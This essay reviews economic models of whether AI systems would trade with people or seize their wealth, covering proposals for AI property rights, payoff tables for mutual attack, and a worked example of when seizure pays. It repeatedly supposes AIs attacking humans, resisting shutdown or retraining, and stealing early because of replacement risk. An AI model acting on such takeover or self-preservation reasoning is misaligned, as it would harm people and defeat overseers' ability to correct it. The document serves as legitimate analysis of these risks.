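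In the third case, an AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have shaky claims to the same people. People respond by producing only what they need to survive. The AI can't steal zinc that no one has produced, so it may pay people in advance to produce it. Thompson bases this on the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

| Situation | A patient AI | An impatient AI |
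|---|---|---|
| A government can punish theft | Trades | Trades |
| Rival AIs, and people can move | Skims | Takes everything, and people leave |
| One AI, and no escape | Taxes | Takes everything, year after year |
| One chance to take anything | Pays in advance | Leaves people at subsistence |

Thompson writes that humanity's welfare worsens at each step, as people lose the protection of the courts, then the chance to leave, and finally the AI's interest in what they will produce later. But his own payoffs don't follow this order. If the AI pays in advance, people do as well as they did under the courts, and better than they do when an AI taxes them. The order reflects how weak people's bargaining position is more than how well off they end up.

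Thompson expects a digital AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But developers often replace their models within months. If an AI estimates a 10 per cent chance each month that its developers will retire it, its chance of lasting the year is only 28 per cent. That is well below two thirds, so it would do better to steal at once.

An AI's patience also protects people only while it needs their output. Using the same figures, suppose an AI knows it will need people for exactly three more years. Stealing immediately brings in 120 over that time, while taxing for two years and stealing everything in the third brings in 180. An AI that expects to have its own robots soon could therefore be very patient and still take everything eventually.

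Thompson says that even an AI that enslaved people would feed, educate and care for them if this raised their output. But many owners of Caribbean sugar plantations worked enslaved people to death because they could buy replacements cheaply, and robots might be even cheaper. Thompson also suggests that people could pay a self-sufficient AI to stop polluting, though such an AI would have little use for anything they could offer.

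### Giving AIs something to lose

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law makes conflict more likely. Because an AI is its owner's property, the owner can switch it off or retrain it when their goals differ, and the AI has reason to prevent this. They model the situation with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
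|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. A contract not to attack would be useless, since after a successful attack there might be no court to enforce it. Giving the AI a right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either, because people would gain by withdrawing it later.

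Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it. An AI could then, for example, trade a vaccine design for computing time to use as it liked. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, each side has gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades, more than a successful attack would bring.

This calculation values distant exchanges as much as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later exchanges would generally just increase the number needed, but it can mean that no number is enough. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, a chance of slightly more than 20 per cent each year that trade will end is enough to make attacking the better choice. More frequent or more valuable trade would make peace much more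 attractive.

Trust matters even when trade is worth more than conquest, because each side still does best to attack if it expects an attack. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, the AI should trade only when it thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that humans will too. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights early, before AIs are dangerous, to show that they intend to cooperate.

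Their plan works only if people have something to sell. They appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that it can pay to buy a service from someone who is worse at it. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, giving up $500 of legal work. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour. An AI might likewise hire people to look after its computers and use its own chips for something more valuable.

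An AI gains from employing people only if doing so doesn't use up whatever the AI is short of. People don't need AI chips to live, so an AI short of chips could gain by hiring them. They do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy might prefer to let them starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a lawyer could do her own tax return in a few seconds, she would pay an accountant very little to do it, however much the accountant needed the money.

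A deal can likewise be better than war for both sides and still be unfair. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. If the AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning and war destroyed only 1 per cent, it would accept nothing below about 98 per cent. Peace would still be possible, but people would get about 2 per cent at most.

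Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI could use its new wealth to become strong enough to stop cooperating. They would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities private. They would also make AIs report how they use computing power, and set penalties based on how much an offence helped an AI towards dominance. People could also discourage war by building a system that would cripple chip production if an AI attacked.

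They argue that these rights would reduce risk overall, because without them any AI able to threaten humanity would almost certainly attack. The prediction of attack follows from the payoffs they chose. If most such AIs wouldn't attack anyway, giving AIs property might help the few that would more than it restrains them.

Two other proposals show that how easily people could shut down a dangerous AI depends on which rights AIs get. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs permanent legal ownership of their weights and of the computing power they need, and argues that AIs would keep to the agreement partly because it protected them from one another. Permanent ownership would make it much harder to threaten a badly behaved AI with shutdown. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to avoid that problem by balancing an AI's rights against people's, as courts do when human rights conflict.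 This could work if officials could switch off a dangerous system before holding a hearing.

### Whether AIs would respect property they could take

*Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that AIs with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly. A takeover might fail, and any ally the AI recruited could expose the plan. An AI that can get rich lawfully may have little reason to accept those risks.

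Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), thinks that AIs might respect human property even after human work had lost all its value. He compares humanity to Alaska, whose total wealth is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could change the constitution, defeat Alaska and divide up its property. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else's property would then look less safe, and people would stop working and investing. AIs that seized human property would similarly have to worry that their own might be taken next.

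If humans own a share *h* of all wealth, AIs own the rest, and the AIs seize humanity's share and divide it in proportion to what they already have, each AI's wealth grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Assadi's argument implies that if the seizure also creates a chance *x* that an AI will later lose everything, the AI gains on average only when *x* is smaller than *h*. When humans own 80 per cent, AIs should seize it unless the risk to each of them is at least 80 per cent. When humans own 1 per cent, a risk of 1 per cent is enough to deter them. People who lived off great wealth while AIs did all the work would therefore be in much more danger than people who owned little.

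The danger to the other owners may also be small if everyone can see why the victims were chosen. In the 1530s Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land. Many other landowners were still willing to invest, and bought the land from him. Assadi expects AIs to divide along lines other than AI against human, especially if people and AIs work together in many organisations. He thinks denying AIs rights would make a joint revolt more likely, because it would give them all the same grievance.

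Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI is far stronger than everyone else or if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly. He gives a software intelligence explosion only a 5 to 10 per cent chance, and expects AIs to find it hard to make binding promises to one another. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says AIs should be free to refuse work, earn wages and own any kind of property that people can. He also argues companies would then have a commercial reason to solve alignment, because an AI would repay its training costs only if it wanted to.

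### Losing control of capital without a theft

Even if AIs never stole anything, owning the economy might not be enough for people to keep control of it. When the Industrial Revolution began, Britain's landed aristocracy dominated Parliament and owned most of the land, which was the country's main form of capital. Few had their land confiscated, but most of the new wealth came from factories, mines and railways. Many industrialists started small and grew by reinvesting their profits, so landowners had little chance to buy a share.

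Some investors could avoid this today by buying a fund that holds shares in every listed company. They would still miss firms that never sold shares, which might include the fastest-growing ones if AIs ran them and used profits to expand. Suppose people own everything at first, but their holdings grow only 1.8-fold each time the economy doubles, because AIs keep the rest of the growth. After ten doublings, people are 357 times as rich but own 35 per cent of the economy.

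Most people would probably be happy to be 357 times as rich, so this kind of loss need not make anyone poor. The Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, long after the aristocracy lost control of British politics. But the family depends on courts and police to protect its property. If AIs did most of that work, people would depend on systems they couldn't overrule or fully understand.

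Owners can also lose practical control while their share stays the same. If AIs manage a company and its shareholders can't judge their work, owning the company may mean little more than receiving whatever dividends the AIs choose to pay. AIs could also persuade voters to change the rules on tax or inheritance. Defenders of property answer that AIs would want stable laws for their own dealings, so they would build on existing human laws. This is a good reason to expect courts and contracts to survive, but less reason to expect them to keep favouring people.

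### What tips the choice

A small example shows how the main assumptions combine. Suppose that an AI owns 10 units of wealth and people own 90. Trade with people brings the AI 4 units a year, and it values each year's gains at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so all future trade is worth 40 units on top of the 10 it already has. An attempt to seize everything has a 60 per cent chance of success and destroys a fifth of all wealth. If it fails, the AI loses everything. The table shows the effect of changing one or two of these figures at a time.

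| Change | Value of seizing | Value of trading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 50 |
| Conflict destroys nothing | 60 | 50 |
| Trade brings 2 units a year | 48 | 30 |
| Each year counts for 80 per cent of the last | 48 | 30 |
| Chance of success rises to 90 per cent | 72 | 50 |
| Chance rises to 90 per cent, but rivals get half of people's wealth | 40 | 50 |

I invented the starting figures and chose them to make the decision close. In practice, several would change together. A more capable AI would be more likely to win, might destroy less in winning and would probably need people less, all of which favour seizure. Strong rivals favour trade if they would fight over the proceeds. But suppose they cooperated so well that the seizure couldn't fail and destroyed nothing. Half of people's wealth would then bring the AI's total to 55, and seizure would again pay better than trade.
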